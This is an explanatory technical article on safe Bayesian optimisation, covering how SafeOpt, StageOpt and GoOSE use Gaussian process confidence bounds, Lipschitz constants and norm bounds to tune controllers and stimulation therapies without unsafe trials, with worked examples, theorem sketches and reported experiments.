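# SafeOpt and safe Bayesian optimisation on a grid: how the Lipschitz constant and the width of the confidence bounds limit exploration

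## Optimising an unknown function when no trial may be unsafe

Safe Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the best setting of a system by experiment when one bad experiment could break equipment or injure someone. The experimenter can choose an input and measure how well it performs, but has no formula linking them, and every measurement takes time or causes wear. The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One of their cases was therapy after spinal cord injury, in which implanted electrodes stimulate the spinal cord. Some stimulation patterns make the leg muscles respond well, others are painful, and nobody knows beforehand which are which. Engineers have since used SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors, rotational drives and legged robots, according to a review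 by Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*.

The running example is a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Its controller is a program that compares noisy measurements of the vehicle's motion with the desired path and sends commands to the motors. A few numbers, the controller parameters, determine how the program reacts, and some settings of them make the vehicle unstable. An engineer can compute a first setting from a mathematical model of the vehicle, but the model is only approximate, so the final tuning has to be done in flight. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) automated this tuning. Each trial is a flight with one setting of the parameters, and the flight record yields a single performance score, which is higher for better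 flying.

### The problem

Write x for an input (one setting of the controller parameters), D for the set of candidate inputs and f(x) for the true performance of x. SafeOpt requires D to be finite, so an engineer with continuous parameters first replaces each range with a grid of evenly spaced values. In trial t the algorithm picks an input x_t and receives the measurement

y_t = f(x_t) + n_t,

where n_t is noise. The aim is to find an input with a high f(x) in few trials, under the condition that

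f(x_t) ≥ h for every trial t.

The engineer sets the safety threshold h in advance and supplies a seed set of one or more inputs already known to be safe. For the quadrotor, the seed is the model-based controller, which keeps the vehicle stable but may fly it poorly.

The condition applies to the true value f(x_t), which is never observed, so an algorithm that receives only noisy scores can at best guarantee it with high probability. Stenger and colleagues apply the condition to the noisy measurement instead, so a low score caused by a gust counts as a violation even if the controller is sound. A threshold on the score also does not directly rule out a crash. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that it should exclude instability, because an unstable vehicle will normally score far below a stable one if the flight lasts long enough. This depends on how the engineer designed the score, which the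 algorithm does not check.

### How this differs from constrained optimisation

Bayesian optimisation without a safety condition fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial, typically where the predicted score is high or very uncertain. It suits expensive experiments, and may need only tens of them for controllers with fewer than about ten parameters. However, the most informative trials tend to be far from the starting controller, and Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the method therefore often tests unstable controllers in flight early on.

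Adding a constraint to the problem does not by itself prevent unsafe trials. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) separates feasibility constraints from safety constraints. A feasibility constraint defines which answers are usable. For instance, an engineer who wants a controller with low energy consumption must cap the tracking error, because otherwise the best answer is a controller that does nothing. Trying a few controllers that track badly does no harm, and it shows the optimiser where the limit lies. Constrained Bayesian optimisation allows such trials, since only the final answer has to satisfy the constraint. Violating a safety constraint does damage during the trial itself, so the algorithm has to locate the boundary while staying on the safe side of it.

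Kim and colleagues place problems with a failure budget between these two cases. The budget is a fixed number of unsafe trials that the experimenter can tolerate, and SafeOpt addresses the case in which it is zero. SafeOpt is the wrong tool for a robot that can fall over without damage. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out that tolerating a few crashes in that case allows bolder exploration and so can lead to a better final controller. A zero budget also rules out practice runs, so the constants in the safety rule must be right before the first flight.

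### Why measurements alone certify nothing new

Suppose the engineer has flown twenty settings, all of them safe, and for simplicity that the scores carry no noise. These scores cannot establish that a twenty-first setting is safe, because for any untested setting x′ there is a function that matches all twenty exactly and drops below h at x′. More flights give the function's value only at the settings flown, so the same problem remains at every other setting. Sui and colleagues say that without assumptions this is "clearly a hopeless task", and add that without a seed set the algorithm would have no way to choose where to begin.

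A regularity assumption, meaning that similar settings have similar scores, lets the algorithm infer that some untested settings are safe. Say the seed scores 1.5, the safety threshold is 0, and the engineer knows that the score never changes by more than 2 per unit of distance between settings. Then every setting within 0.75 of the seed is safe, since the score cannot fall by more than 1.5 over that distance. The algorithm can test those settings and, from any that score well, infer that settings farther away are also safe. But if a band of unsafe settings surrounds the seed and is too wide for this reasoning to cross, a safe algorithm will never reach a better region on the far side.

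Noise makes a measured score differ from the true one, so the engineer needs to know how precisely the measurements determine f at a given input and how far f can fall between that input and a neighbour. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process to estimate the first and a Lipschitz constant to bound the second.

### The Gaussian process model

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. To specify one, the engineer chooses a mean function, usually zero after rescaling the scores, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

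k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d(x, x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the inputs, s is the standard deviation of f(x) before any measurement, and ℓ is the length scale. Two inputs half a length scale apart have correlation 0.88. At one length scale the correlation is 0.61, at two it is 0.14, and at three it has all but vanished. The kernel also fixes how smooth the model expects f to be. As the monograph *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains, random functions from a GP with the squared-exponential kernel are infinitely differentiable, while the Matérn kernels, the other popular family, allow rougher ones.

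After t trials the GP gives a predicted value and a variance for every input, tested or not:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ Y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here Y is the column of measured scores, K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of tested inputs, k(x) is the column of kernel values between x and each tested input, I is the identity matrix and σₙ² is the variance of the noise. The scores Y appear only in the formula for μ. For a fixed kernel, the standard deviation σ(x) therefore depends on the inputs tested in the flights but not on the scores measured, so a surprising score does not widen it.

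With s = 1, σₙ² = 0.01 and a single flight at the seed that scores 1.5, the formulas give μ = 1.49 and σ = 0.10 at the seed. Half a length scale away they give 1.31 and 0.48, and one length scale away 0.90 and 0.80. At two length scales the prediction is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.99, which is nearly what the model assumed before any flight.

The confidence interval at x runs from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), where β is the confidence multiplier. With β = 2, the value Berkenkamp and colleagues used in their flights, the interval is 1.29 to 1.68 at the seed and 0.35 to 2.27 half a length scale away.

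For a safety guarantee, these intervals must contain f at every input and after every trial simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of failure. This is a stronger requirement than a 95 per cent interval at one point. Fiedler and colleagues also stress that the quadrotor has one fixed performance function and only the noise is random, whereas the GP formulas treat the function itself as a random draw. Deriving a guarantee about a fixed function from μ and σ therefore requires an assumption about that function.

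### The norm bound

The assumption concerns a space of functions that belongs to the kernel, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). It consists of all weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred on different inputs, f = Σᵢ aᵢ k(·, xᵢ), together with the limits of such sums. For a finite sum the RKHS norm ‖f‖ follows from

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The norm grows when f takes large values and when f varies quickly relative to the length scale. For the squared-exponential kernel with s = 1, a function that equals 1 at one input and −1 at another must have a norm of at least 1.5 if the inputs are two length scales apart, and at least 4.1 if they are half a length scale apart.

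The norm bound B is a number that the engineer asserts to be at least ‖f‖. One consequence is that |f(x)| ≤ B·√k(x, x), so f never strays further than B prior standard deviations from zero. The consequence that matters for safety concerns the prediction error. When the measurements carry no noise,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · σ(x) ≤ B · σ(x),

an inequality used in a proof in *A probabilistic Taylor expansion with Gaussian processes* (2021). The reason is that σ(x) equals the largest error the prediction can make at x over all functions of norm 1, and a function with a norm B times as large can produce an error B times as large. Without noise, β = B would therefore be enough. Noisy measurements require a larger β, with an added allowance for the noise. (Sui and colleagues use the same letters differently: their multiplier is the square root of their β, and their B bounds the squared norm.)

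### What L, B and β each do

The Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on how much f can change per unit of distance:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all x and x′.

It is valid if it is at least as large as the true maximum slope.

| Symbol | What it bounds or sets | Units | Where SafeOpt uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | The change in f between two inputs, per unit of distance | Performance score per unit of input distance | Carrying a lower bound from one input to another |
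| B | The RKHS norm of f, its size and roughness relative to the kernel | None, if k(x, x) is a variance in squared score units | Only inside the calculation of β |
| β | The number of standard deviations from the prediction to either end of the interval | None | The width of the confidence interval at every input |

It is a common mistake to think that a larger L widens the GP's confidence intervals. L appears nowhere in the formulas for μ, σ or β. It enters when SafeOpt asks whether an input x′ is safe, and the answer is yes if some already certified input x satisfies

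lower bound at x − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

In the single-flight example with h = 0, the lower bound at the seed is 1.29, and an input x′ lies half a length scale away. If L is 2 per length scale, the bound carried to x′ is 0.29, and x′ is certified. If L is 3, the carried bound is −0.21, and x′ is not certified, even though both GP intervals are unchanged. If L is 2 but β rises from 2 to 3, as a larger B might require, the interval at the seed widens to 1.19–1.78, and the carried bound falls to 0.19. The GP's own interval at x′ widens much more, from 0.35–2.27 to −0.12–2.75, because β multiplies a standard deviation that is nearly five times as large there.

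B and L are easy to confuse because both restrict how fast f can vary, and a norm bound implies a Lipschitz constant. For the squared-exponential kernel, the difference f(x) − f(x′) is at most B·√(2s² − 2k(x, x′)), which is at most (B·s/ℓ)·d(x, x′), so B·s/ℓ is always a valid L. However, a Lipschitz constant does not imply a norm bound. The function |x| has slope at most 1, but on a continuous range no finite B covers it, because it has a corner and the RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel contains only infinitely differentiable functions. On a finite grid, every function has a finite norm under this kernel, though the norm can be very large for a function that matches the kernel badly.

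If B is too small, the confidence intervals can miss the true performance even at settings the quadrotor has already flown. If L is too small, SafeOpt can certify an unsafe neighbouring setting even when the intervals are correct, because performance can drop below the threshold faster than L allows.

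## How SafeOpt chooses the next trial

Before each trial, SafeOpt uses the confidence intervals and the Lipschitz constant L to certify candidates as safe. Among these, it identifies expanders, which might let it certify more candidates if measured, and maximisers, which might still be the best input. It then tests the expander or maximiser with the widest confidence interval. The procedure, by Sui and colleagues, has no setting for balancing exploration against optimisation.

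### The algorithm line by line

The engineer supplies the grid D, the GP prior (kernel and noise level), L, the seed set S₀ and h. SafeOpt uses B and the accepted risk δ only to set β_t, the confidence multiplier in trial t.

SafeOpt begins by giving every seed the interval [h, ∞), because the engineer has vouched that it is safe but not that it performs well. All other candidates start with the whole real line. In trial t, SafeOpt computes the GP's interval from the measurements so far and keeps only the part that overlaps with the interval it already had:

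C_t(x) = C_{t−1}(x) ∩ [μ_{t−1}(x) − β_t σ_{t−1}(x), μ_{t−1}(x) + β_t σ_{t−1}(x)].

The interval C_t(x) has lower end ℓ_t(x), upper end u_t(x) and width w_t(x) = u_t(x) − ℓ_t(x). SafeOpt keeps only the overlap between the old interval and the one the GP now gives. For example, if the old interval was [0.4, 1.4] and the GP now gives [0.3, 1.2], the new interval is [0.4, 1.2]. If both intervals contain f(x), so does their overlap. Lower bounds therefore never fall and upper bounds never rise, so an input that SafeOpt has certified stays certified.

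This permanence is a weakness when an interval is wrong, because a lower bound that is too high stays too high no matter how many low scores follow. Lau, Srivastava and Bopardikar (2023) point out in *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* that the old and new intervals may also fail to overlap, which leaves the algorithm with no interval to use. At least one of the intervals must then exclude the true value of f, so a careful implementation would stop. In their simulations of a SafeOpt variant, Lau and colleagues used the plain GP intervals without intersecting them, because this gave better results.

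With the intervals in hand, SafeOpt computes the safe set:

S_t = all x′ in D for which some x in S_{t−1} satisfies ℓ_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

This is the Lipschitz rule introduced earlier, which does not use the GP's own prediction at x′. Only inputs in the previous safe set S_{t−1} can certify others as safe, so even if each input in a long row could certify the next, the safe set would need one trial per input to extend along the row.

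To find the expanders, the algorithm repeats the calculation with the upper bound. An input x in S_t is an expander if at least one x′ outside S_t satisfies

u_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

An input x′ would become certifiable if f(x) turned out to be as high as its interval allows. Sui and colleagues define a function that counts these inputs, but the algorithm only checks whether the count is above zero, so an expander that might certify fifty new inputs has no priority over an expander that might certify one.

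The maximisers are the members of S_t whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in S_t. Any other certified input is certainly worse than some alternative, provided the intervals are correct. SafeOpt then picks

x_t = the input with the largest w_t(x) among all expanders and maximisers,

tests it, adds the score to the data and starts again. A certified input that is neither an expander nor a maximiser gets no further trials, because its upper bound cannot rise, the best lower bound cannot fall and the safe set cannot shrink. If the engineer stops the run after trial t, the input to use is x̂_t, the certified input with the highest lower bound. It need not be the input with the highest measured score, which may owe its rank to noise.

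### One iteration by hand

Suppose the six candidates are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, with h = 0 and L = 5. Extending a bound from one candidate to another therefore lowers it by 0.5 per grid step. The safe set so far is {0, 0.1}, with confidence intervals of [0.6, 1.0] at 0 and [0.4, 1.4] at 0.1.

SafeOpt first checks whether it can certify 0.2 as safe. The bound carried from 0 is 0.6 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.4, and the bound carried from 0.1 is 0.4 − 5 × 0.1 = −0.1. Both are below the threshold, so the safe set does not change.

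| Input | Interval | Width | Upper bound carried to 0.2 | to 0.3 | to 0.4 | Expander? | Maximiser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.6, 1.0] | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | Yes, just | Yes |
| 0.1 | [0.4, 1.4] | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | Yes | Yes |

The input 0 is only just an expander, because a true value of exactly 1.0 there would certify 0.2 as safe. Both 0 and 0.1 are also maximisers, because their upper bounds exceed the best lower bound, 0.6. SafeOpt tests 0.1 because its confidence interval is wider.

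Suppose the measurement shrinks that interval to [0.9, 1.1]. The bound carried to 0.2 is now 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so 0.2 enters the safe set. The bound carried to 0.3 is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, which is too low to add 0.3.

For the next trial, suppose that the interval at 0 has not changed and that the GP gives [0.3, 1.7] at 0.2. SafeOpt can no longer use 0 to certify new inputs, since its upper bound carried to 0.3 is −0.5, but 0 remains a maximiser because its upper bound of 1.0 is above the best lower bound, now 0.9. The widths are 0.4 at 0, 0.2 at 0.1 and 1.4 at 0.2, so SafeOpt chooses the widest interval and tries 0.2, the input it certified last. This is typical of the method, because new members of the safe set tend to have wide intervals.

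If the interval at 0.1 had instead shrunk to [0.4, 0.6], the carried lower bound would still have been −0.1 and the safe set would not have grown. The next trial would have gone to 0, whose interval was then the wider of the two. Sui and colleagues use the term "stage" for a run of trials during which the safe set does not change. A stage can last many trials, because SafeOpt may have to measure the same few inputs repeatedly before a lower bound rises enough to expand the safe set.

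### The reachable set

Whether the algorithm can reach the input 0.5 depends on the true function. Suppose f is 0.8, 1.0, 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1 at the six candidates. These values are consistent with L = 5, since no two neighbours differ by more than 0.5. All six inputs are safe, and the best is 0.5, where f is 1.1.

Because measurements are noisy, an algorithm can only learn f up to some error ε > 0. Sui and colleagues use this to define a one-step reachability operator. For a set S of inputs,

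R_ε(S) consists of S and every x in D for which some x′ in S satisfies f(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h.

The formula uses the true f, so nobody can compute R_ε during an experiment. R_ε(S) contains the inputs that an algorithm could certify as safe after measuring f to within ε at every input in S. Applying R_ε again adds any inputs that can be certified from the new ones. Starting from S₀ on a finite grid, the set stops growing after finitely many rounds, and the result is the reachable set R̄_ε(S₀).

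In the example, let ε = 0.1 and start from {0, 0.1}. The first application adds 0.2, because 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4. The second adds 0.3, because 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.1. The process then stops, because the value at 0.3 is only 0.3, less than the 0.5 subtracted for the step to 0.4, and the inputs with higher values are too far from 0.4. The reachable set is {0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3}. With ε = 0.25, the set would not include 0.3, because 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.5 is negative.

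So SafeOpt never tests the best input, although every input on the way to it is safe. A stretch of mediocre scores is enough to stop it, because L forces it to allow for a steep fall that this function does not have. Sui and colleagues accordingly do not measure their algorithm against the global maximum. Their benchmark is the reachable optimum,

f*_ε = the largest f(x) over all x in R̄_ε(S₀),

which is 1.0 in the example, at the input 0.1. They argue that no algorithm able to learn f only up to ε could certify anything outside the reachable set. That holds for reasoning from L alone. A method that also trusted the GP's predictions at untested inputs could certify more.

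### The guarantee

The main theorem of the 2015 paper covers safety and performance together. It rests on these assumptions:

- f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, and the algorithm has a valid L.
- The RKHS norm of f is at most B.
- The noise has mean zero given everything that has happened so far, and its size never exceeds a fixed bound.
- The seed set is not empty, and every input in it is safe.
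- The grid is finite, and β_t follows a formula that combines B, δ and the information gain γ_t.

The information gain is the largest mutual information that t measurements can have with f under the GP model. The noise condition excludes normally distributed noise, which the GP formulas assume, because such noise can be arbitrarily large. A later confidence bound, which Fiedler and colleagues describe as the one most commonly used in analyses of SafeOpt-type methods, also covers normal noise.

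Let t* be the smallest whole number of trials that satisfies

t* / (β_{t*}² γ_{t*}) ≥ C₁ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², with C₁ = 8 / log(1 + σₙ⁻²),

where |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of inputs in the reachable set for ε = 0, and the prior variance of f is 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following hold:

- f(x_t) ≥ h in every trial t ≥ 1.
- f(x̂_t) ≥ f*_ε − ε for every t ≥ t*.

With δ = 0.05, an engineer accepts a 5 per cent chance that anything goes wrong during the whole run, which is much less risk than 5 per cent per flight.

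The stopping time t* grows with the size of the reachable set and with 1/ε², so halving the tolerated error at least quadruples it. It is also very pessimistic. Since γ is at least the information gain from a single measurement, ½ log(1 + σₙ⁻²), the condition implies t* ≥ 4β²(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1)/ε². For the six candidates, with four reachable inputs, ε = 0.1 and β held at 2, t* is at least 8,000 trials.

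In practice, far fewer trials than t* would be enough. SafeOpt does not use ε when it chooses trials, but an engineer can stop the run once no expander or maximiser has an interval wider than ε, and Sui and colleagues show that x̂_t then meets the same performance guarantee. With a noise variance of 0.01, sixteen measurements at one input narrow its interval to 0.1, so the four reachable inputs need at most 64 trials in total. The bound t* proves that the run ends, but it is a poor estimate of how many flights to book.

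### Why the theorem holds

The 2015 paper only sketches the proof. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) proves the same steps as short lemmas for a variant with the same safe-set rule. All of these steps hold if the confidence intervals contain f at every input in every trial, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

Given that event, safety takes two lines. The seeds are safe by assumption. If SafeOpt certifies x′ from a safe input x, then

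h ≤ ℓ_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ f(x′).

The middle step holds because the interval at x is correct, and the last step holds because L is valid. By induction, every input that SafeOpt certifies is safe, as long as both properties hold at every stage of the induction.

The performance guarantee takes more work. While the safe set stays the same, the sets of expanders and maximisers can only shrink, because upper bounds never rise and lower bounds never fall. The widest interval among them therefore shrinks too. A measurement at an input with a large σ reveals much about f, and the total that t measurements can reveal is at most γ_t, so σ cannot stay large for long at the inputs that SafeOpt picks. After t − t₀ trials in the same stage, the width at the chosen input is at most

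√(C₁ β_t² γ_t / (t − t₀)).

Setting this equal to ε gives the longest that a stage can last before all the relevant intervals are narrower than ε.

Suppose that every expander's interval is narrower than ε, but some reachable input is still missing from the safe set. Then some missing input x lies within one step of a certified input z, so that f(z) − ε − L · d(z, x) ≥ h. Since u_t(z) ≥ f(z), z is an expander, and its interval is narrower than ε. Its lower bound is therefore at least f(z) − ε, which is high enough to certify x and add it to the safe set. So if the safe set does not grow, it already contains every reachable input.

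Each growing stage adds at least one input to the safe set, which never extends beyond R̄₀(S₀), so there are at most as many growing stages as reachable inputs. One further stage narrows the maximisers' confidence intervals until x̂_t is within ε of the reachable optimum. This gives the factor |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1. The near-optimality guarantee depends on this count, although the safety argument does not. As Lau and colleagues note, the near-optimality guarantee therefore does not carry over easily to a continuous range, where there would be infinitely many reachable inputs.

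### The experiments of 2015

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two simpler rules. GP-UCB, a standard method without a safety condition, tests the input with the highest upper bound anywhere on the grid. Safe-UCB, a heuristic they built for the comparison, does the same but only within the safe set, which it computes the same way SafeOpt does. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB therefore differ only in how they choose trials from the safe set.

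The synthetic test used 100 random functions drawn from a GP with a squared-exponential kernel, on a 50 by 50 grid over the unit square. Each run started from a random safe seed and lasted 100 trials, with 100 different seeds per function. The Lipschitz constant L was estimated from the gradients of several functions drawn from the same GP. The performance measure was regret, the gap between the reachable optimum and the best value tested so far.

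SafeOpt had lower regret than Safe-UCB on average. Inputs at the edge of the safe set often score only slightly above the threshold, and Safe-UCB skips them because it always picks the input with the highest upper bound. It can then get stuck at a local optimum, while SafeOpt measures those edge inputs and expands the safe set past them. GP-UCB reached negative regret, meaning it found better inputs than any safe method could reach, but it tested a number of unsafe inputs on the way. The paper describes SafeOpt and Safe-UCB as "very unlikely" to test values below the threshold. It shows histograms of the tested values but gives no count of violations.

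The second test used MovieLens-100k, which contains 943 people's ratings of 1,682 films. Each algorithm had to recommend films to a new user while avoiding any that the user would rate below the mean of all ratings. Sui and colleagues described each film by 20 numbers derived from other users' ratings, which let them model the ratings as a GP with a linear kernel. The algorithms could choose only among films that the user had rated. Each run had 300 trials.

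For one user the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold, but GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, did not. Across users, GP-UCB violated the threshold considerably sooner than SafeOpt and Safe-UCB, which also made unsafe recommendations, but "only very rarely". When allowed to continue after a violation, GP-UCB covered nearly all of the reachable set, but with a lower mean rating. SafeOpt reached slightly more films than Safe-UCB. All three methods found a top-rated film quickly because ratings take only five values, so this test shows little about the speed of optimisation.

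The third data set came from rats with spinal cord injuries. It contains the muscle activity that followed 351 electrical stimulations with 126 electrode configurations, each described by four coordinates giving the positions of the cathode and anode. The task was to find configurations that produced a strong response while keeping the response above a minimum. Again, GP-UCB quickly violated the threshold, and SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set. The two safe methods had very similar mean responses, both clearly better than GP-UCB's.

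These results support the selection rule more than the guarantee. The synthetic functions were deliberately drawn from the same GP that the algorithm used as its model, and in the rat experiments the kernel was fitted to experimental data that would not be available before a first real trial. Fiedler and colleagues note that the SafeOpt paper does not report its exact settings, and they infer from its descriptions that it used a heuristic instead of the theorem's confidence multiplier. If so, the theorem did not apply to the runs in which SafeOpt stayed safe.

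### StageOpt: expand first, optimise afterwards

SafeOpt compares the interval widths of expanders and maximisers directly. This makes sense when one function measures both safety and performance, but in many applications they are different quantities. For example, a robot hand may have to maximise its grip force while staying below a temperature limit, and widths in newtons and degrees are not comparable. If the performance function varies ten times as much as the safety function, its intervals will tend to be about ten times as wide, and a rule that picks the widest interval will use most of its trials on performance.

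StageOpt, which Sui, Zhuang and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids the comparison by separating expansion from optimisation. It models performance and each safety function with separate GPs, and an input must satisfy the Lipschitz rule for every safety function. In the expansion stage, StageOpt always tests the expander with the widest safety interval. Once every expander's safety interval is narrower than ε, or after a fixed number of trials, it switches to an ordinary optimiser such as GP-UCB, restricted to the safe set.

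Separating the stages saves trials mainly in the second stage, where GP-UCB concentrates on inputs that look good, whereas SafeOpt would keep measuring whatever is most uncertain. The separation can also make each trial simpler. In a clinical study, doctors can spend the first stage asking only whether a stimulation is comfortable and measure its benefit later. The worst-case bound on the expansion stage has the same form as SafeOpt's t*, so the theory does not guarantee fewer trials.

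In simulations on a 25 by 25 grid, with 30 random combinations of functions, 10 seeds each and 100 trials per run, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found a near-best input sooner, though the gap was not large. With a single safety function the two methods performed much the same, and over the first 40 trials their safe sets grew similarly.

The paper also reports one of the few uses of such a method on a human patient. Over ten weeks, a person with tetraplegia took part in 564 trials of spinal stimulation, in which StageOpt chose electrode patterns to improve hand grip and tested no unsafe ones. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns outperformed the physicians' best choice. The study had one patient and no control, and StageOpt assumes that the patient's response to a given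 pattern stays the same over time. If the patient's grip improved for other reasons, such as practice, the later patterns would have looked better than they were.

### GoOSE: expand only where the optimiser wants to go

StageOpt still maps the whole safe region, including parts that cannot contain the optimum. Suppose SafeOpt or StageOpt has found an input with a lower bound of 0.9, and an input at the edge of the safe set has the confidence interval [0.1, 0.7]. The edge input cannot be the best, but both methods will measure it if a value of 0.7 could certify a neighbour as safe, even if the GP gives that neighbour almost no chance of a high score.

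*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) proposed GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration) to avoid such trials. GoOSE wraps around an existing optimiser that has no safety constraints. The optimiser proposes an input, and GoOSE checks it against two sets. The pessimistic set contains every input that the lower bounds can certify as safe. It grows by the same Lipschitz rule as SafeOpt's safe set, as *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) confirms, but GoOSE applies the rule repeatedly within a single trial, so a row of inputs that can certify one another enters at once. The optimistic set contains every input that might still become certifiable if the true values equalled the upper bounds minus ε.

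If the proposal is in the pessimistic set, GoOSE tests it. If not, GoOSE looks for uncertified inputs on a promising path to the proposal and measures certified inputs that could bring those into the pessimistic set, starting with the most uncertain. It skips any input whose interval is already narrower than ε. GoOSE continues until it certifies the proposal or the proposal drops out of the optimistic set, in which case the optimiser must suggest another input.

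GoOSE avoids the trials that SafeOpt and StageOpt use on parts of the boundary that are irrelevant to the inputs the optimiser proposes. If the optimiser proposes inputs everywhere, GoOSE saves no trials, and its worst-case bound is again proportional to the number of reachable inputs divided by ε². Turchetta and colleagues tested it with GP-UCB as the optimiser on random functions, using 200 grid points in one dimension and a 25 by 25 grid in two. Its average regret fell faster than that of SafeOpt and StageOpt. The advantage was larger in two dimensions, where the boundary of the safe set has more points on which trials can be wasted.

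This measure counts every trial, so it favours GoOSE by penalising a method for each low-scoring exploratory test as well as for finding the optimum late. The experiments also used a fixed β of 3 and certified inputs from the GP's intervals instead of L, because L is hard to estimate. The comparison therefore provides evidence about the choice of trials, but does not test the Lipschitz rule that all three methods share in theory.

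The same idea works when the inputs are places a vehicle has to travel through. In simulations of a Mars rover on real terrain maps, GoOSE found its first safe path with 30 per cent of the measurements that an earlier safe-exploration method needed. The earlier method could not take the destination into account.

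## How the confidence multiplier widens the bounds

The GoOSE experiments fixed the confidence multiplier β at 3. SafeOpt's safety theorem requires a β calculated from the norm bound B, the accepted risk δ and the information gain γ, which can come to about 700 even for a small problem. Newer formulas give between 10 and 15 for the same problem, still several times the values that engineers use. SafeOpt can certify an unsafe setting if β is too small, but a β that is too large keeps the lower bounds so low that a run can end before SafeOpt certifies anything new.

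### Two errors in every prediction

Without noise, β = B would be enough, because the only error would be interpolation error, which comes from having data at only a few inputs. When the scores are noisy, some of the noise carries over into the prediction μ, so β must be larger to cover this second error.

Suppose the quadrotor flies several times with the same setting. Let r be the true standard deviation of the noise and σₙ the standard deviation the engineer entered in the GP model. The noise left in the prediction has a standard deviation of at most (r/σₙ)·σ(x), which equals σ(x) if the model has the right noise level. Allowing only one σ(x) for noise would still be much too small, because the intervals must hold at all inputs and after all trials simultaneously. SafeOpt also picks each input based on earlier noisy scores, so a proof cannot treat the errors as independent.

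### Three formulas for the same guarantee

The first formulas came with GP-UCB, the optimiser without a safety condition that served as a comparison for SafeOpt. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, began with the easier case in which f really is a random draw from the GP and the grid is finite. There they used

β_t = √(2 ln(|D| t² π² / 6δ)),

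where |D| is the number of inputs on the grid. The formula divides the accepted risk among all inputs and all trials, so each single interval has to be very reliable. For a grid of 2,500 inputs, δ = 0.01 and t = 10, it gives 5.9. B does not appear, because the GP already states how likely each function is.

An engineer with one fixed performance function needs a different formula. For a function of norm at most B and noise that never exceeds a known bound, Srinivas and colleagues proved a second result, which SafeOpt adopted:

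β_t = √(2B² + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ)).

Sui and colleagues define β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ), where B bounds the squared norm, so a norm of 10 enters as B = 100. The confidence multiplier is the square root of β_t, so anyone who sets β to 2 expecting a multiplier of 2 gets only 1.41.

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, replaced the formula with

β_t = B + r √(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

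A single inequality that holds simultaneously after every trial can bound the accumulated noise of the whole run. This narrows the intervals by a factor that grows roughly as ln^{3/2} t. It also relaxes the condition on the noise, which now needs only tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation r. Normal noise qualifies, as does zero-mean noise that always lies between −r and r.

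Suppose t = 10, δ = 0.01, γ = 5, the norm B is 10 and the noise level is 0.01. In the older formula, 2B² contributes 200 and the other term about 494,400, so β, the square root of their sum, is about 703. It would still be about 703 if B were zero. In the newer formula, B contributes 10 and the noise allowance about 0.05, so β is about 10.05, and doubling B nearly doubles the width of every interval.

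The remaining difficulty is calculating γ, the largest amount of information that any choice of t inputs could yield. Srinivas and colleagues note that finding this maximum exactly is NP-hard, so in practice it can be done only for small cases. A greedy search that always adds the most uncertain input is guaranteed to reach at least 63 per cent of the maximum, so an engineer can use its result to calculate an upper limit on γ. For the squared-exponential kernel with d parameters, γ grows no faster than a multiple of (ln t)^{d+1}.

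A run has only one actual sequence of inputs, and the algorithm knows what it is. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, therefore replaced γ with a quantity computed from the tested inputs. Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis of 2012 already implied a slightly tighter version, which, as Fiedler and colleagues remark in their 2024 paper, machine-learning researchers have seldom used:

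β_t = B + (r/σₙ) √(ln det(I + K/σₙ²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

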